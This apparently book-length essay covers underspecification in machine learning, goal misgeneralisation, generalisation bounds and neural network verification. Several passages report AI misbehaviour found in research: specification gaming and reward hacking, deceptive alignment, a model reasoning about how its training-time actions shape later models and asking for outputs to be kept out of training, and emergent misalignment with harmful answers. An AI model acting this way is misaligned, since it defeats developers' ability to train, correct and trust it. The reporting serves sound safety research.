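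Some evidence suggests that correction works on current models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes changes ranging from the training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the two models came out less than two months apart and probably had similar training, so OpenAI would have had to fix serious specification gaming very quickly with new methods. This is a reason for caution, but it rests on guesses about the training. Gray Swan, an outside tester, found a low rate of gaming in the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which fits OpenAI's account better than the critic's, at least for the kinds of gaming that Gray Swan tested.

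A test that guided a correction no longer supports a statistical bound, so each correction leaves less evidence for checking whether it worked.

Corrections to a target are also less precise than corrections to a program. De Gouw and colleagues proved that their correction to TimSort stopped the crashes. A developer who changes a reward has to retrain the model, and retraining may alter behaviour unrelated to the original fault.

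## Why the same score allows different behaviour

Better tests would have caught the fake compiler in *SpecBench*. But even a target without errors may not fully determine how a system behaves, because the score depends only on the cases used to compute it. Many systems can do equally well on those cases and behave differently on others.

### One set of data, two epidemics

This can happen in a model with only two parameters, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show with a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people, I, therefore changes early on at the rate

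dI/dt = (β − 1/D) I

Early case counts determine the growth rate of an epidemic, β − 1/D, but not the transmission rate β or the infectious period D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The number of people infected peaks when new infections equal recoveries, which happens once the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/(βD). This share is a third for the first pair and about 71 per cent for the second. At the peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and 4.5 per cent in the second.

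The pair of parameter values that gradient descent returns depends on where it starts. More precise early case counts would hardly help identify the correct pair, but a doctor who knew how long patients stay infectious could identify it.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with nearly the same average loss on cases like the training data. Let R(f) be this average loss for a model f, R* the lowest value the procedure can reach, and ε a small tolerance. The candidates are then all the models with

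R(f) ≤ R* + ε

*Underspecification* matters when models with the same score give different outputs on cases unlike the training data. An ordinary test uses cases like the training data, so it can't show which of these models someone has. A statistical bound from such a test may be valid for all of them.

Some failures have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model with the best possible score would have used them. Training the network again would probably have produced the same fault, whereas repeating an underspecified procedure may produce a different fault.

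### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues used this difference in the first broad demonstration of underspecification. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. For BiT, a larger network, they made 30 copies that differed only in the last stage of training. They tested every copy on ordinary photographs, altered photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

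| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

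But most of the failure was common to all the copies. Pixelation cost the average ResNet-50 about 56 percentage points, which is far more than the difference between a good seed and a bad one. Average accuracy also hides some of the variation. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images on average, compared with about 25 per cent of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. (Part of the increase is to be expected, since two models that are usually wrong can be wrong in different ways.)

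The researchers found similar variation in language. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. On sentences about people in various jobs, the versions differed in how closely their choices followed the actual share of women in each job, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. Ten versions of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The evidence from a network for skin conditions was weaker. Only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than chance would easily explain, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

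Later work on language models has had more mixed results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and found that some were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds give to the next word. The models diverged sharply during training, and only the larger ones later became more alike again. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Larger size therefore seems to make behaviour more consistent across seeds, but least in unusual cases, where a guarantee would be most useful.

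Similar behaviour can also come from different internal mechanisms. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how small models learn to tell which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. Models with different seeds learned this in much the same way, but their most important attention heads were in different layers. Someone who had explained one of these models would have to redo at least part of the work for a retrained copy.

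### CoinRun and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play it, giving 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. This reward matched what they wanted the network to do, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. "Reach the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward on every training level, and further training on those levels could not have favoured one over the other.

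The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the system's skills carry over to the new situation but it uses them for something other than the intended goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent system.

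Success rates alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. A player that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and the trained network may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

A small change to the training data can greatly reduce this problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. A similar problem in a maze was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in the top right corner, then varied the cheese's position within a region around that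 corner. The network kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

These remedies work only if someone notices the ambiguity. It is easy to see in CoinRun but harder to see in another of the maze experiments, where the network learned to reach a yellow line. The reward did not distinguish between the line's colour and its shape, and when the network was offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

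Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds. This shows a weakness in testing for underspecification by changing the seed. If training always resolves an ambiguity in the same way, all the copies will behave alike, and a developer may conclude that the data determined the behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues accept that their method finds only some of the possible models.

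### Systems that search for themselves

The CoinRun network behaves as if its goal were to go right, but this doesn't show that anything inside the network represents a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider systems that do represent one. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by a criterion represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and so is a program that compares possible plans. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search.

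Hubinger and colleagues argue that gradient descent, itself an optimiser, could produce a network that is also an optimiser. Gradient descent selects a network for its outputs. On some tasks, a network can produce good outputs by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best, so training may find a network that does this. Such a network needs a criterion for ranking plans, and no programmer has written it. Training ensures only that the criterion led to high scores on the training cases.

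Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red and the reward is for reaching a door. A network that plans routes to doors and one that plans routes to anything red would both earn the full reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second network would still plan routes, but to the red objects instead of the doors. The paper calls the task of matching a network's own criterion to the optimisation target *inner alignment*. Matching the target to what the designers want is *outer alignment*, so errors in the target itself are outer alignment problems.

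"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares a trained system whose objective differs from the one it was trained on with humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who care about other things and may decide not to have children. The paper offers the comparison only as an illustration, and says that the conditions under which training produces optimisers are very poorly understood. Coding agents now routinely write out and revise plans, so it is no longer far-fetched that a trained system would plan. The argument also depends on a single stable criterion guiding those plans, which is much less clear.

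In the most worrying version, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, the system works out what the target rewards and scores well so that training doesn't remove a different goal. A high score would then be no evidence that the system had the intended goal. To deceive effectively in this way, a system would have to consider how its behaviour in training affects its later behaviour.

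*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard tests in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future models, and took this into account in deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and it appeared in tests that did not mention training. Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model, including requests to leave certain outputs out of training.

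GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals, so this is not a case of deceptive alignment. But Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This reasoning also makes training scores harder to interpret, because a model's behaviour in training may depend on what it expects training to do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated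 to coding, such as that AI should enslave humans, or that a user who was fed up with her husband should hire a hitman.

Of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the test questions, 20 per cent were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. They chose the questions to reveal it, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

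In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a security class. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. They suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content, and insecure code no longer suggests malice when the user has asked for it.

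Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used different training data and produced it in three families of models, including in a model with only half a billion parameters.

The same training data can produce either narrow or broad misalignment. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained to give bad medical advice, with a penalty for changing their behaviour on other subjects. These models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Without such a penalty, training tends to produce broad misalignment, which *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found to be more stable and more efficient. A comment on the first paper suggests that this happens because a narrowly misaligned model has to recognise when a question is medical, and occasional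 mistakes in doing so raise its loss sharply. A model that gives bad advice on everything never makes those mistakes.

If this is right, the broad version may score slightly better even on the narrow task, so developers can't expect to avoid it by lowering the loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules, and none improved behaviour on other subjects without raising the training loss. The penalty works because it adds information about what the model should do on those subjects, much as knowing how long patients stay infectious settles the epidemic forecast.

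Cheating in training can have similar effects. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment clearly increased when models began to game their rewards, while models that never learned to showed no such increase. When the researchers trained models with prompts that presented the gaming as acceptable, the models still gamed their rewards but otherwise behaved about as well as those that never had.

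The researchers also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, by training a model on documents saying that gaming rewards was compatible with being well aligned. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates against it, but the training did not prevent the wider misalignment. Training can evidently change how a model describes its behaviour without changing what it learns from that behaviour. Reframing can be very effective, but so far developers have to find out by experiment which kind will work.

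### The dispute over simple functions

The seriousness of this problem depends partly on how training chooses among systems that fit the data. One pessimistic argument is based on the number of such systems. Suppose a system receives ten yes-or-no inputs, which allow 1,024 combinations, and must give a yes-or-no answer to each combination. If the training data cover 1,000 combinations, 24 remain, and 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) different functions fit the data perfectly. Only one of them is right on all 24. A real network has far more possible inputs and ways to go wrong, so by this reasoning it looks almost certain that training will return something other than the intended system.

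A function picked at random from those counted would, on average, get half of the 24 remaining inputs right. Trained networks usually do much better than that on new cases like the training data, so training must strongly favour some functions over others.

A common view is that gradient descent favours simple functions. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the network's output. A function that needs few neurons leaves many weights free, so it takes up a larger region of the possible settings and gradient descent is more likely to find it. Counting all functions as equally likely ignores these differences in size.

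Some evidence suggests that training is fairly regular. In 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues found that paths of consistently low loss connect networks from separate training runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four small language models with different seeds had strikingly similar large-scale structure, though they developed somewhat differently. And if training had wildly unpredictable results, it would be hard to explain why models trained on written principles follow them as often as Guo and Wolfe found. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that training a powerful AI twice might produce different preferences each time. These results count against that suggestion but don't refute it, because the book is about systems more powerful than any in these studies.

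Training can consistently produce the wrong behaviour. In CoinRun, "go right" was probably easier to learn than "find the coin", and the network learned it with every reported seed. Broad misalignment also seems to be an easier solution than narrow misalignment. A preference for simple functions helps when the intended behaviour is the simplest one that fits the data, but does harm when another behaviour that fits is simpler. What counts as simple also depends on the network, and people may not be able to predict it. Experts surveyed before the first results on emergent misalignment were published did not foresee them.

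The counting argument therefore fails as it stands, but its conclusion that data alone cannot single out the intended system survives. Something else has to make the choice, and at present it is a set of tendencies that researchers understand only in part. This is better than chance, because people can study such tendencies and choose data that work with them. It isn't a guarantee, since nobody has stated and proved what these tendencies will do on cases unlike the training data. (Generalisation bounds, the main theorems about performance on new cases, usually assume that those cases come from the same source.)

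### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that if a large set of models all predict about equally well on the same data, the set is likely to include at least one that people can understand. Researchers call such a set a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. D'Amour and colleagues say their work is closely related to research on these sets.

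Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues used a computer search to find a list of three if-then rules, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

This argument also relies on there being many possible models, but unlike the pessimistic one, it doesn't assume anything about which model ordinary training would return. People can restrict the search to readable models and see how well the best one scores. If it scores as well as an unrestricted model, they lose nothing on the target and can check what the model relies on. For example, anyone who wanted a model that finds coins would easily notice if its rule were "go right" instead.

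The search may also not find anything good enough. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as a defendant's age or a patient's blood pressure. For images and language, nobody has found a model that people can read in full and that matches the best networks. The sparse language models that Gao and colleagues trained are a step in that direction, but they are inefficient.

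## What can be tested and proved about a trained network

Even when nobody can read a network in full, people can test it, bound its average error with statistics, or prove that it behaves correctly on every input in a stated range. Testing works on a network of any size, but it cannot establish very low failure rates. Proofs become hard to find as networks grow.

### Testing for very low failure rates

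Aviation regulators expect a failure that could bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce this to 34 years, but the testing would have to start again after any change to the system, such as retraining a network.

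Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways round this, including redundancy. If two systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Tests can establish the first figure, but Butler and Finelli argue that confirming the independence would take about as much testing as before. There was also evidence against independence, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson had collected 27 independently written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Trained networks have the same problem. When D'Amour and colleagues pixelated images, most of the loss in accuracy was common to all 50 copies of their classifier.

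Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask how confident a long run without failures should make someone. Suppose that a person begins by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible, and the system then runs for T hours without failing. A system with rate λ survives that long with probability e^(−λT), so the person's updated belief gives each rate a weight of Te^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over these weights gives

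∫ Te^(−λT) e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. After 10,000 hours, its chance of lasting another billion is about 1 in 100,000. Someone with a more favourable starting belief would get a better figure, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a feasible amount of testing can justify a billion-hour claim only to a person who nearly believed it already.

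Simulation can supply more test hours, since a network often runs much faster than real time, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Experiments on a physical test rig revealed problems with requirements that the arm had appeared to meet in simulation.

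Both 1993 papers were about ordinary software, but their arguments don't depend on how a system was made. Tests alone can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, whether the system was designed by hand or found by optimisation.

### Generalisation bounds

If the same tests helped to choose the system, an ordinary test bound fails, but a *generalisation bound* still holds because it accounts for the number of candidates the search could have returned.

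Take one candidate, fixed in advance, and n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the candidate's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than ε. This chance is at most e^(−2nε²). With N candidates, the chance that it happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting Ne^(−2nε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

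R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where R(f) is the true error rate of candidate f and R̂(f) is its error rate on the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every candidate at once, including whichever one the search picks. The bound assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases.

With 10,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ at 5 per cent, the square root adds only 2.5 percentage points to the measured error. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and with that many candidates it adds about 3,330 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous* because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

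Researchers can get a better bound by giving each candidate a probability P(f) before seeing the data, with higher probabilities for candidates they consider more plausible. The ln N in the formula then becomes ln(1/P(f)). If they favour networks with short descriptions, a network that fits in a 1,000-bit file adds only about 19 points to the bound. *PAC-Bayes* theory extends this approach to procedures that choose among networks at random.

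*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to a much smaller search, in which the model's weights stay fixed and an optimiser looks for the best prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The formula above then adds 33 points with 1,000 examples, but with 100 examples the bound is vacuous again. If researchers had given higher probability to prompts that read like ordinary text, so that the chosen prompt had a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the formula would add 47 points with 100 examples.

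The usual measure for a whole language model is its loss in bits per token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so a useful bound has to be lower. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved such a bound in 2023 for models trained to be highly compressible. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of features it uses, about ten thousand, rather than by its number of weights.

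| Model | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

These bounds used 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous, while Gemma's was still useful at 15.42 bits. The larger model has the better bound, which is encouraging because a bound based on the number of weights would be better for the smaller one.

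The guarantees are still very weak. A loss of 13.60 bits is what a model would get by guessing among about 12,400 equally likely tokens, while Gemma's measured loss corresponds to guessing among about 86. The bounds also apply only to average loss, so a model could meet them and still fail badly on rare inputs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the approach to models that learn from automatically checked answers.

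### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated set. A *verifier* takes a network's weights, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds for the whole set or to find a *counterexample*, an input for which the condition fails. It may run out of time before doing either.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

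y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Can y be negative?

The quickest method tracks only the smallest and largest values that each part of the network can take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The output y is the first ReLU minus the second, so y ≥ 0 − 1 = −1.

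This is true but too weak. For y to equal −1, the first term would have to be 0, which requires x₁ = 0, and the second would have to be 1, which requires x₁ = 1. The intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same x₁.

A verifier can do better by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. The first ReLU has no effect here, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. So

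y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

which is closer, but still leaves room for a negative output.

The remaining error comes from the second ReLU, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU returns its input unchanged, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0. If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is 0, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0. The two cases cover every input, so y is never negative.

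Most leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting, a method called *branch and bound*. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The verifier calculates a bound for the whole problem. If that bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. It then calculates a new bound for each case and keeps splitting those that remain unresolved.

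Each split can double the number of cases, so n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. No known method avoids this kind of growth on every network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, the problem that SPEAR was written to solve. One can translate such a formula into a network whose inputs stand for the formula's variables and whose output reaches a certain value only if some assignment makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to decide any formula quickly.

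In practice, bounds settle many ReLUs without a split, as they did for x₁ + x₂. Ren and colleagues list tree sizes of 163 to 2,535 cases for five image classifiers. Their method of skipping some cases reduced average running time by 17 to 30 per cent. Elsaleh and colleagues made verification up to 1.9 times as fast by reusing what the verifier had learned from similar questions. In the worst case, however, one more undecided ReLU doubles the work, which cancels these gains.

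### Which networks the verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on the same networks and questions. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 30 sets of problems, 553 networks and 3,618 questions (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks in both years ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

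The most common property was *local robustness*. The verifier must prove that the network gives an image the same label however the pixels change, as long as no value changes by more than a small amount ε. Other properties included that a controller keeps a machine stable, or that an output moves in the right direction when an input rises.

The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. In the main part of the 2026 contest it solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the problem sets were:

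| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Keeps a simulated drone stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Valid in every state within bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
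| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network, partly because some of the questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and had only two or three layers, yet the winner left more than a third of the questions about them unanswered. Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find.

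The broadest guarantees, such as those for safety certificates, cover every state in which a machine might operate, but the networks involved have between two and six inputs. For an image classifier, each proof covers only images very similar to one picture. The largest network in the contest, VGG16, comes from a 2022 problem set, so the maximum network size has not grown since then.

Researchers measure a classifier's *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be robust and easy to verify. One labelled 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent with ε at 2/255. A wider version labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3 per cent. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and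 ran out of time on 14 per cent of the wider network's images. With ε at 8/255, the best network had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent.

In theory, people could always replace a network with a similar one that they can verify using simple intervals. However, the known method of constructing the replacement probably takes exponential time, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

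Controllers raise a further difficulty because each output affects the next input. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses *reachability analysis*. The verifier takes a set of starting states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. The verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states to see whether any starting state could lead to them. The computation required rises steeply with the number of quantities needed to describe a state. The proof depends on the equations for how the machine moves and on the assumed size of outside disturbances.

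### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the 2026 contest, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One early-stage tool gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, most of which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote over two months, finished second with no penalties.

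The organisers can catch a false "proved" only if they know the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT received full marks for declaring all 200 properties proved, while the winner proved 123. That problem set excludes cases for which its creators could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

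Another tool, SobolBox, sometimes reports "proved" after sampling inputs and searching for the worst output. Its author acknowledges that this is not a sound proof, but the tool still got full marks on two problem sets, where its results matched those of tools that do look for proofs.

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert are stronger in this respect because a separate program checked their steps. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers produce proofs others can check. They also note that many verifiers work with exact real numbers, while the network computes with rounded ones.

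### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter build a new classifier from an existing network without analysing the network's weights. To label an image, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label.

The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the original network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, and p is more than a half, then the new classifier's label cannot change until someone moves the image by at least

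r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. The distance r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The theorem holds because a small shift in the image leaves the two clouds of noisy copies mostly overlapping, so the winning label can lose only a limited share of its votes.

If σ is 0.5, p is 0.9 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, then r is 0.64. A change of this size could alter one value a lot, but if it is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical colour image, each changes by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

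Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is above 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, and r is about 2.7σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, r rises only to about 4σ. The guarantee is partly statistical, though the developer generates the noise and so knows that it has the right distribution. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection, at a distance of 0.5. The method works for networks of any size, but it guarantees only the new classifier's answers, and each answer takes many runs of the original.

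Like most local robustness proofs, randomised smoothing defines the changes it covers by their size rather than their meaning. Alur and colleagues point out that changes in real use come from things like rain, fog and people altering a scene. Fog can change nearly every pixel by a large amount without changing what is in the picture.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

A verifier usually starts without knowing how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether an explanation of this would help. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

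With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, someone could run the network on all 16.8 million lists. This would give its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64. The researchers studied the weights and learned that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. A proof can use this to cover many lists at once by working out, for each possible largest number, the most attention the other numbers could draw away from it.

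Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding led to tighter bounds. An error in the researchers' account could weaken the bound but could not produce a false guarantee, because the proof checks the account against the actual weights. This deals with Christiano's worry about explanations that people write after training, since the guarantee does not depend on where the explanation came from or whether it sounds plausible.

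The main obstacle was a build-up of small errors. The researchers' description of the main pattern in the weights left small errors with no apparent pattern. These mostly cancel in practice, but a short proof can't cover each one separately, so it has to allow for the case where they all push in the worst direction. The lost precision then accumulates through the network, much as it does with intervals.

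In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from earlier explanations of such networks, although those had seemed convincing, so attempting a proof is evidently a demanding test of an explanation.

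*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to pretrained language models, at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It takes a finding about one input, such as which word an attention head attends to most, and tries to prove that it holds throughout a region of similar inputs. The result can depend on the region's shape. Two heads in BERT-tiny looked the same when the region was a small ball around one input, but differed when it was built from five paraphrases of a sentence. These proofs cover parts of a model's computation and don't guarantee that its answers are right.

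### Properties without a formal specification

Many properties people want have not been stated precisely enough to prove. Participants in Alur and colleagues' workshop offered definitions of safety ranging from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen". A verifier can work with the first but not the second. The participants also agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

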